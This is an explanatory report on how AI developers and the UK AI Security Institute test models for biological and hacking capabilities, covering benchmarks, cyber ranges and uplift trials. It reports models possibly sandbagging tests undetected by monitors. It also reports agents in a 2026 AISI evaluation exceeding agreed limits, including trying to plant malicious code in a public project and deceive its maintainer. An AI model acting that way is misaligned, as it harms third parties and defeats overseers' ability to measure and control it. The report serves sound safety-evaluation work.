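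Even less is public about nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration tested Claude's knowledge of nuclear and radiological dangers by adapting methods that Anthropic had developed for other weapons. Government specialists can compare a model's answers with classified facts, which a company's own consultants could rarely do. In its public account, Anthropic disclosed that the testing was under way but gave no results.

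By 2026, expert panels were often asked mainly how much a model could help people who were already skilled. Developers publish the panels' verdicts in system cards, the reports on testing and safeguards that accompany a new model. According to *Section 2*, an online digest of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, experts found that in both biology and chemistry the model was a useful "force multiplier", meaning it could make capable people more productive, but was not capable of novel insights. Only two experts gave the verdict on chemistry, both with experience of defence against chemical weapons.

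Anthropic treated the later Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons but judged that it fell short of the threshold for new ones. In the system card, of which *claude fable 5* is a copy, Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups. A model can do that and still fall short of the higher threshold, which concerns whether it can replace rare specialists.

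Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, published in September, covers one model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain biology and hacking tasks. Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards, so what users can get from the model depends on which form they use.

For the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the nonprofit SecureBio had its own experts in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics question a helpful-only version of OpenAI's model. They found that it gave experts meaningful help with work that could serve good or harmful ends, but a person still had to supervise it because its judgement and sense of perspective were limited.

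OpenAI tried a different kind of probing on GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026. Turner (2026) quotes the company's description in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. Two leading experts in pandemic science used a helpful-only version to look for sensitive ideas about existing and new threats. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate a non-specialist looking for an idea to pursue. They worked in a secure environment and shared no details outside the testing group. They concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation".

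This is reassuring about the kind of person the experts imitated, but it is a poor guide to what a trained biologist could get from the model with detailed prompts and many attempts. It also doesn't contradict SecureBio's verdict on the earlier model, because SecureBio's staff used their own expertise in the conversation, while the pandemic experts waited to see what the model would come up with by itself.

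### Turning expertise into a test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is meant to measure what virologists know about experiments that go wrong. Virologists who had PhDs or were studying for them wrote and reviewed its 322 questions. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. To get any credit, the person or model must select every true statement and no false ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cites SecureBio's finding that 36 virology experts averaged 22.1%, and that the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%.

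The all-or-nothing marking helps to explain why experts score so low. Suppose an expert judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, and a question has seven statements. If the judgements are independent, the chance of getting the whole question right is

0.8^7 ≈ 0.21, or 21%.

An expert who scores 22% may therefore know a good deal about nearly every question. The marking also exaggerates differences. A model that judged 93% of the statements correctly would score about 60% on such questions, almost three times the expert's score, although it judged only 13 more statements in every hundred correctly. But guessing hardly helps, because someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get only one in 16 four-statement questions right, and one in 1,024 ten-statement questions.

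Anthropic reported that Claude went from below the expert virologists' baseline on this test to comfortably above it in the year to March 2025. Later models have improved more slowly. SecureBio measured scores of about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-2026 and 57.8% for GPT-6 Astra. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the newest model scored about 61%, against an expert baseline that SecureBio now gives as 21.6%. SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models and no step change in biological ability.

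SecureBio has also written a second version of the test that is harder to answer through shortcuts, such as clues in the wording. GPT-6.2 Astra, like GPT-6 Astra before it, scored about the same on both versions, which is good evidence that shortcuts do not explain the high scores.

Scores on harder material have even fallen. World-Class Biology is a set of open questions about niche facts that only a handful of specialists know. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, nine percentage points more than OpenAI's previous flagship, but OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 61.6% when SecureBio tested it. GPT-5.6 Sol had already beaten every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, as earlier OpenAI models had. Once models reach that level, testers learn nothing about a new one from the fact that it beats the experts, even if its score is still far from 100%.

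LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests a wider range of practical biology skills, including understanding laboratory protocols, working with DNA and protein sequences, planning how to clone a piece of DNA, and reading scientific figures. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet exceeded the expert baseline on cloning and was close to it on protocols and sequences, but remained worse than experts at reading figures. A single average would have hidden this unevenness, which matters for a threat model because a person who can read figures may need help only with the tasks the model does well.

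OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA, the protocol part of LAB-Bench, to require short written answers, a format that is harder and more like real use. Each question puts a serious error into a published procedure, describes the failed result, and asks how to fix it. For comparison, 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience took the same test.

Published procedures may have been in a model's training data, so OpenAI also keeps two private tests. One, which it built with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, covers "tacit" knowledge, which people pick up from colleagues or by trying a procedure themselves. For the other, TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote out 52 protocols they had personally used, changing several steps if a protocol came from a publication. They then wrote three questions about errors in each protocol. The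 table gives GPT-6 Astra's results on all four tests, as reported by OpenAI in September 2026.

| Test | Questions | Expert threshold | Score with refusals as failures | Score with refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, short answers | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
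| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

In three of the tests, the threshold is roughly the score of an expert who did better than 80% of the others. In the tacit-knowledge test, it is the score experts would get as a group if their most common answer to each question counted as the group's answer. OpenAI believes that this test and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated, meaning their scores no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones, and is considering retiring both.

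### How marking and refusals change a score

The tacit-knowledge result depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. The two percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. The model scores well below the experts if refusals count as failures, and above them if refusals count as successes. To reach the 80% threshold, it would have needed to answer 10 of the 16 refused questions correctly. SecureBio leaves refused questions out, which here would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. That assumes the refused questions were no harder than the rest.

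OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper limit on a model's ability. But this can make a model appear more capable just because its developer has trained it to refuse more often. OpenAI attributes most of the large jump in some of GPT-6 Astra's scores to the model's safety training. In several tests for its higher, Critical threshold, OpenAI also used a helpful-only model, which avoids this problem.

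Refusal rates can reveal faults in safeguards, as SecureBio found when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra in October 2026. One task concerned getting past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of these requests, while earlier pre-release models had refused them all. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. The versions with all their safeguards in place had refused throughout, so if SecureBio had tested only those, it would not have noticed that the model had almost stopped refusing without the filters.

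The form of the answer also matters. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, who worked on such tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, write in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that the institute prefers open questions to multiple choice, because a model can get a multiple-choice question right by ruling out the wrong answers. Open questions are also closer to how people use a chatbot. But the answers are usually 100 to 400 words long, so somebody has to decide what counts as correct.

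Small flaws in the marking instructions can cause a right answer to be marked wrong. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen give the example of a question that asks only for the name of the current British prime minister. If the instructions also mention when the prime minister took office, an automated marker may deduct points from an answer that gives just the name. The institute's staff usually try draft questions on people or models two or three times and revise both the questions and the instructions before using them. They also give credit for partly correct answers. If they marked answers only as right or wrong, a model that was getting closer to the answer would score zero until it succeeded, and testers would miss the early warning.

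Experts cannot mark thousands of long answers, so the institute has another model do it. To check its marking, experts usually grade 50 answers from each new AI system in each test. The staff compare the experts' grades with the model's using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report typical values between 0.75 and 0.90 for finished tests. The staff also check whether the marker favours answers from people or from particular models. A marker that worked well on an older model's answers may fail on a stronger model's, so they repeat the check when the new system is much more capable or comes from an unfamiliar family.

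Human baselines also have problems. When the institute tried paying people a basic rate for each answer and a bonus for each correct one, some typed a quick wrong answer to hard questions and moved on, which would make a model look better by comparison. Only 12 experts took TroubleshootingBench, so OpenAI's threshold depends largely on the scores of the best two or three, and one unusually strong or weak participant could change it.

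### Unpublished experiments and simulated laboratories

As models passed the question tests, OpenAI turned to tasks with unpublished answers. These tasks relate to its Critical threshold for biology, which covers models that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or carry out the whole engineering process without a person. In one test, described in the GPT-6 Astra card, the model received laboratory measurements for about half of 411 small changes to a human protein and predicted the results for the rest. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, it scored 0.40, below OpenAI's threshold of 0.60 for the test. The model also fell short on the other three tests, including one on the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria.

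OpenAI found these thresholds difficult to set. It based those for the three new tests on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to revise them. The tasks are also only stand-ins for designing something dangerous. The protein itself poses no threat, and predicting the effect of a known change is easier than inventing a useful one. OpenAI argues that this makes a low score more informative, since a model that does badly at the constrained task would probably do badly at the open-ended one.

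Two older tests that OpenAI is retiring show how hard it is to write a good test. In the first, the model had to find which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but OpenAI did not tell the model this. Some versions in training inferred it from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true". Even so, the final GPT-6 Astra scored 0%. Someone who knew that exactly one protein was correct and guessed at random would score about 20%, so the zero probably reflects the model's approach to the question more than its knowledge of proteins.

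In the other retired test, the model designed DNA sequences and a second AI system predicted how well they would work. OpenAI recognised that a model might score higher just by learning to imitate the second system's mistakes, so its newer tests use more real laboratory results.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) divides the company's biology tests into those for the High threshold, those for the Critical threshold, and those for information only. OpenAI again rated its new models High. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that scores had fallen slightly on the High tests and risen slightly overall on the Critical tests. He worried that the models might be recognising the tests and deliberately underperforming. Nobody has shown that they did, but OpenAI had already found that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to underperform, it could do so without its monitors noticing.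 This makes a small fall in a score harder to interpret.

The new card also introduced some exploratory tests, which Turner quotes. For Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly. The model receives a hypothesis and the background to an experiment, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. A model that did this well could help researchers choose which ideas to test. The results cannot have been in the model's training data, but there are only 21 of them. If each counted once as right or wrong, coin tosses would get at least 14 right about 9% of the time, so a score of two-thirds would be weak evidence of skill.

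In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to devise and build new computational methods for predicting properties such as how stable a protein is or how a gene is regulated. OpenAI measures each method's accuracy and grades its originality separately, reasoning that scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of research that are hard to foresee. Separate grades are useful because a method can have either quality without the other. Accuracy is easy to check against real results, but judging originality depends on what the grader already knows about the field.

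Sequitur Research ran a third exercise, a simulation of several weeks of laboratory work. GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of its first findings. It planned the experiment, operated simulated instruments, handled samples, recovered from mistakes and interpreted the data, all without human steering once it had started. The exercise is closer to real work than any written question, but a simulated sample can fail only in ways the programmers allowed for. The exercise also assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, so it is more relevant to a well-funded team than to an amateur. OpenAI has not yet set a score at which it would become concerned.

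### From answers to laboratory work

Critics object that answering questions correctly does not demonstrate practical laboratory skill. The public tests may also be too easy to settle the matter. Models have outscored the experts on them for more than a year, yet nobody can say how much closer this brings a novice to a weapon.

Testers accept much of this. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen warn against "exam-like" questions unlike those a real user would ask, and add that testers may need further evidence that even instructions as good as an expert's help people do better at a real task. Shanghai AI Lab faced the same limit in its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It tested 18 models from China, the United States and Europe, many of them open-weight, on hazardous knowledge and on finding errors in laboratory protocols. It could not rule out that most of them had reached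 its "yellow zone", in which it recommends stronger protections and controlled release, but said it would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment to claim anything more.

OpenAI, too, has acknowledged a gap between its tests and ordinary laboratory work. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which it published in November 2026, points out that such work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Tests built around charts and images chosen for scientific papers may miss that ambiguity. OpenAI's new test, BioBasicsBench, has AI agents interpret raw data from 100 routine tasks. This addresses the complaint that the questions are too tidy, but the agents still only interpret experiments that somebody else carried out.

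Developers reply that they do not treat a high score as proof that a novice could make a weapon. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as High in biology as a precaution, because the model passed the expert threshold on three of the four tests. OpenAI also chose tests of troubleshooting and tacit knowledge because novices find these skills hardest to learn from written instructions. Although a model cannot do the lab work itself, it can tell a beginner what went wrong, which is often what the beginner most needs to know.

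The reply is strongest for models that fail the tests. A model that cannot find a glaring error in a published protocol is unlikely to be able to guide a beginner through a difficult one, provided the testers have drawn out its full ability. Cheap question tests could therefore show that weak models were unlikely to be dangerous, but they can no longer do this for the strongest models, and passing them does not show how dangerous a model is. ProtocolQA is the only one of the four tests on which GPT-6 Astra still falls short of the threshold. OpenAI says further studies of people working in real laboratories could change the model's High rating.

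## AI agents in hacking exercises and simulated networks

Testers can check a model's hacking ability far more directly than its ability to help with a biological weapon, because hacking happens entirely on computers. They can build a mock target and tell the model to break in. A program can confirm success by checking for something that only an intruder could have obtained, so no specialist has to judge whether a written plan would have worked. The testers can then reset the target and give the next model the same test.

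In these tests, an AI agent actually carries out an attack, and examiners can check whether it succeeded. But the tests leave out some real-world conditions, mainly the people who would normally be defending the network. Their absence makes the most striking results of 2026 harder to interpret.

### Hacking puzzles

The simplest exercise is a capture-the-flag task. Its author hides a string of characters, the "flag", behind a deliberate weakness in a program or website. The solver must find the weakness, work out how to use it, and read the string. Many of these puzzles come from competitions for people, so they range from school level to tasks that take professionals a day. Each tests a few skills in isolation, and the solver knows that an answer exists, which someone attacking a real company can't assume.

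In March 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude had gone from solving less than a quarter of one set of high-school hacking puzzles to nearly all of them in under a year. The company wrote extra puzzles to make sure that the model wasn't relying on answers from its training data. On Cybench, a harder public set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of the puzzles within five attempts, compared with about 5% for Anthropic's best model a year earlier.

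Claude still had clear weaknesses. It struggled to find flaws in programs whose source code it could not read. It could not get through a simulated network of about 50 machines unaided, but it could with Incalmo, a toolkit that researchers had built for the purpose. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), conducted with the security firm Pattern Labs that July, found that the larger of two new models was markedly better at changing its approach when something failed. Earlier models had tended to waste long runs by repeating the same unsuccessful attempt.

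The AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its puzzles into levels, from those for people without special training to those for experts. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could solve expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

Hacking puzzles soon stop distinguishing strong models from weak ones. AISI also keeps a set of self-contained tasks, each with an estimate of how long a human expert would need, up to 12 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, with a fairly small token budget, Mythos Preview solved on every attempt all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and solved the last on every attempt once AISI lifted the token limit. AISI could therefore no longer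 use these tasks to measure how much more the models could do. It also had few human timings for the six tasks, so their difficulty is uncertain.

A test made from real software flaws can also become less informative as the flaws age. ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw and measures whether it can develop a complete working attack. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an online commentary, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have seen the older flaws, and published explanations of them, during training. The newer flaws may also be harder. In either case, the perfect score was a poor forecast of how the model would do on newer flaws.

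### From puzzles to networks

A real intrusion is a long series of tasks, with later ones depending on earlier ones. The attacker has to learn how an unfamiliar network fits together, break into one machine, use what they find there to reach another, and keep track of everything for hours or days. To test whether AI agents (models that choose and carry out their own steps) can do this, AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent works towards a set goal.

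One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small company. It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the entire network, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. Counting steps gives testers a warning they would miss if they recorded only whether a model finished, since models that fail can stop at very different points.

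AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. A small gain on each step could explain the increase. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate on each from 96.3% to 98.4% would raise the share of finished runs from 30% to 60%. But with only ten attempts per version, the difference could easily be due to chance.

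A second range, Cooling Tower, provided the stronger evidence of improvement. It includes computers that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it, but the newer version did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI noted that it had learned little about attacks on industrial equipment from the earlier failures, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. Both versions had the same name, so if a developer tests an early version and releases a later one, the published results may already be out of date.

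Both ranges were easy targets because they had no defenders and little defensive software, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had been given access to their networks. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

### How AISI built Zero Energy

AISI next tried to answer that question with a much harder range called Zero Energy. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-security agency, helped review the design.

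The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate areas for office work, administration, and research and development. Its protections include a special workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software on individual machines. The agent started on a computer connected to the network but had no login for the company's systems. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research area and to prove it had done so by recovering a particular credential, but gave it no further guidance.

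The designers planted a way through each of AISI's earlier ranges, but not through Zero Energy. A planted route guarantees that a solution exists, so any failure is due to the agent. Without one, an agent might fail because it is too weak or because no solution exists. But a success is stronger evidence of the agent's ability, because it has found a route that the designers did not put there.

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. The table gives the median time for each model's runs.

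| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Even if that run counted as a failure, GPT-6 Astra would have succeeded in more than 90% of its runs.

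Twelve successes in a row are unlikely to be luck. A model that succeeded half the time would do this in only about one of every 4,000 sets of twelve runs, and the result is compatible, at the 95% level, with any true success rate above about 78%. But AISI ran all twelve tests on one network design, so that range applies only to this network and does not show how often GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed against the networks of different companies.

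AISI was also struck that the models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier ranges.

### Which conclusions hold up

The most awkward limitation is that a misconfigured router in the range let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. They could therefore skip a layer of defence that AISI had meant them to get through. Real companies make such mistakes too, and real attackers exploit them, but the result is still poor evidence that the models can break into a correctly configured network from outside.

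The result is better evidence of what the Astra models can do once they can reach the inside of the network. They still had no login and still had to take control of the network's most sensitive part. GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison model, failed every time. If the router had the same fault in Sol's runs, the easier start alone cannot explain why the newer models succeeded. The difference between the generations is therefore better supported than the claim that either Astra model can defeat a hardened company's defenses.

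Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team and no person or AI system responding to alarms. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted most of a day, which might have given an alert team time to notice the attack and disconnect the affected machines. The test cannot show whether a team would have noticed, or whether the model would have acted more cautiously if being caught had mattered.

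*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on the company's individual challenges in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and using software flaws, up from 85%. On avoiding detection, the two models were almost level, at 52% and 51%. These results suggest that the newer model is better at getting through defences but hardly better at staying unnoticed. A cyber range without human defenders gives much more weight to the first skill.

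Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This seems to contradict AISI's finding, but the two may have meant different things by "hardened", and Zero Energy had some weaknesses. AISI had switched off a group of Windows protections, including one that shields stored credentials, because it did not work well inside the simulation. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, so the missing updates may matter more than in an ordinary year. Until the same model attempts both sets of targets under the same conditions, it is hard to say which finding better indicates how a well-run company would fare.

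Some of the simplifications may have made the task harder. Zero Energy was small and tidy, with no real employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in most organisations. It also had none of the cloud services that most companies now rely on, which could have helped either the attacker or the defender. The agent worked without human help, and AISI thinks that a person steering it, a better scaffold or a larger budget could improve the results. The results therefore do not set an upper limit on what the models can do, even though Zero Energy lacked defences that a real company might have.

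AISI had to disable the models' hacking safeguards to measure their ability, so a member of the public could not simply repeat the exercise for $168. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get round these safeguards, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still answers roughly one request in twelve, but repeating the exercise would take 15 hours of cooperation, and OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers risky. The price is more relevant to someone who has stolen a model or has access to a version without safeguards.

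AISI did not measure uplift either. The models needed no human skill during the run, which suggests that they could help a beginner a lot. But someone would still have to choose a target, connect the agent to its network, and use what it found. A trial with human attackers could measure how much of the whole job the model takes over.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for hacking, its highest rating, when it launched the model in November. AISI considers its own results consistent with that rating for both Astra models. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical is whether a model can break into many real systems, which a single simulated network cannot show. The other is whether it can carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. Zero Energy comes close to that test, though there are doubts about how hardened the network was.

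The NCSC acted before those doubts were settled. It called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), and told organisations to reassess their risk and expose fewer of their systems to the internet. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer. The NCSC's advice is sensible even if the models turn out to be weaker than they look, since a company loses little by following it.

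### Models that anyone can download

When Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, publishes a model's weights, it gives up most of the control that OpenAI keeps over its models, such as the ability to refuse a customer, watch for misuse or withdraw a model. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, released a joint study of Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared the model with others on ExploitBench, among other things. That test matters for a downloadable model because attackers can target anyone who has not yet installed the fix for an announced software flaw. A model that quickly turns known flaws into working attacks gives users less time to update.

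Open weights also change how to interpret a test with the safeguards off. Such a test shows the worst case for a model that people can use only through its developer's service, but users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so the test shows roughly what any reasonably skilled user can get from it. The expensive hardware that large models need is still an obstacle, but people can rent it.

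Publishing a model's weights also makes the safety margin harder to set. If a developer controls access, the margin only has to last until the next test, when the developer can still tighten the safeguards or restrict the model. Nobody can recall published weights, and people may keep improving the tools around them for years. An order like the one that suspended access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 could not remove copies of Kimi K3 from computers around the world. If a test finds a dangerous ability after publication, defenders can still use the result as a warning, but the developer can no longer use it to decide whether to publish.

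An open-weight model also affects how testers judge other models when they compare them with what is already available. If a free model can do most of what an attacker needs, a commercial model of similar ability with stronger safeguards adds little to what the attacker can do. Joint government assessments are useful because they can establish what freely available models can do, and no single developer is well placed to assess its competitors' models.

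Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that in November 2026 the NCSC linked a rise in AI-assisted attacks partly to "cheap, capable open models". The NCSC also blamed people who illegally resell access to commercial models, so keeping models' weights private does not stop every attacker from using them. Open weights also help defenders, since a hospital or a small security firm can run such a model on its own systems without sending confidential data to another company.

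### The cost of a realistic test

A hacking test is more informative if the agent has what a real attacker would have, including internet access, but this also makes the test riskier. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, reported that some of the agents had acted against real people and organisations while trying to complete their task.

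In the evaluation, seven models attempted two ranges over 122 runs. AISI identified 19 actions outside the agreed limits, spread over 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models stayed within the limits in all 44 of their runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

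The figure of one fifth needs careful interpretation because the runs were not independent. One agent left material online for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used it. A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort. Dependence between runs also matters for ordinary scores, since testers who run a model ten times usually assume that each attempt starts afresh. If one attempt can help the next, a high success rate may be partly due to what earlier agents left behind.

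AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking, so the agents had not escaped. In some runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules, but an agent with correct instructions sometimes acted the same way. AISI could not tell when the agents had recognised that their targets were real and when they had treated them as part of the exercise. It had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admitted that it had not reconsidered quickly enough as the models improved.

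AISI stopped all related evaluations and isolated the machines within about an hour of discovering the problem. It told the people and organisations affected, worked with the software platform GitHub to remove what the agents had left there, and said it planned to have METR carry out an independent review. It also paused its riskiest hacking tests. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned that detecting such behaviour after the fact would not be enough (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

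Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic methods, Martin reported in September. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, and Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on July 30. These accidents are evidence about what the models can do, because the targets were real. But they are weak evidence about how the models would fare against well-defended organisations, since basic methods work best where defences are poor.

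By October 1, AISI had made three changes and could resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff now have to justify internet access for each evaluation, whereas hacking tests previously had it by default. Monitoring tracks the agents as they work and can block actions outside the task. The institute also designs its tests assuming that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. A range with no planted route, like Zero Energy, cannot pass that last check in the usual way, so its testers rely more on containment.

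Tighter limits make a test less like a real attack. An agent that cannot look up documentation or download a tool may fail at something a criminal's agent could do, and testers would have to consider that their own restrictions may have caused the failure. They can reduce this problem by supplying approved tools and copies of reference material inside the range, but they have to guess what the agent will need. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from November 10 to 13, about six weeks after introducing the new controls, and the model still solved the range every time.

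## Trials comparing people with and without a model

An uplift trial directly measures how much a person gains from having a model, which neither the biology question tests nor AISI's simulated networks did. Researchers give the same task to people with a model and people without one, and compare the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word "uplift" because it implies an improvement, which the evidence does not always support. The caution is reasonable, since a model can also mislead people or waste their time.

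### How a trial works

Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model. If participants chose, the most enthusiastic computer users might all pick the model, and a difference in results could come from the people rather than the model. Both groups can usually search the internet, so any difference is an estimate of what the model adds to a search engine. Search engines now answer many queries with AI summaries, which researchers have to block for the group without the model.

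Whoever marks the results should not know which group produced them, because a marker who expects the model to help may score its users generously. The participants always know whether they have a model, which may affect how hard they try.

The task has to resemble a step towards harm without causing any. Participants may write a plan that never leaves a secure room, or do laboratory work with a harmless organism. Researchers have to assume more about the harmful task when they use a safer substitute. For OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), specialists based each of five written tasks on a different biological agent, so that nobody who completed all five would learn how to make any one weapon.

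The same results can look impressive or trivial depending on how researchers express them. Suppose 80 people try to mend a stopped clock and another 80 try to mend a punctured tyre. In each trial, half the people can use a model as well as the internet.

| Task | Success, internet only | Success with a model | Difference | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 2 of 40 (5%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 7.5 points | 2.5 | 0.5 to 12 |
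| Tyre | 24 of 40 (60%) | 27 of 40 (67.5%) | 7.5 points | 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.6 |

In each trial, three more people succeeded with the model than without it, but "two and a half times as many people mended the clock" sounds far more dramatic than "three more people did". The confidence interval shows which true ratios are reasonably compatible with the data. For the clock, the model could have done anything from halving people's chances to multiplying them by twelve, so its effect remains very uncertain. With ten times as many people and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to between 1.5 and 4.1, and the researchers could be fairly confident that the model helped.

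### Two studies of 2023 models

RAND, an American research institute, had teams of three play malicious groups planning a biological attack (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two also had a model. Three extra teams with models had different mixes of experience. Each of the 15 teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

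Eight specialists in biology or security scored the plans' biological and operational feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (no visible flaw). RAND combined the two scores by multiplying them and taking the square root. A plan with 9 for biology and 1 for operations would therefore score 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5. The lower score is appropriate because a plan that is operationally unworkable will fail even if its biology is sound.

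RAND found no statistically significant difference between teams with and without a model. AI CERTs reports that teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives the p-value as 0.64. If the models had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. But only four teams lacked a model, so changing one of those teams' scores by four points would have changed the group's average by one point. Mouton and colleagues thought differences between the teams probably mattered much more than access to a model.

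OpenAI's study individually tested 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 people with at least one university biology course. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and everyone had up to five hours for the five tasks. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the model raised the experts' average score by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25.

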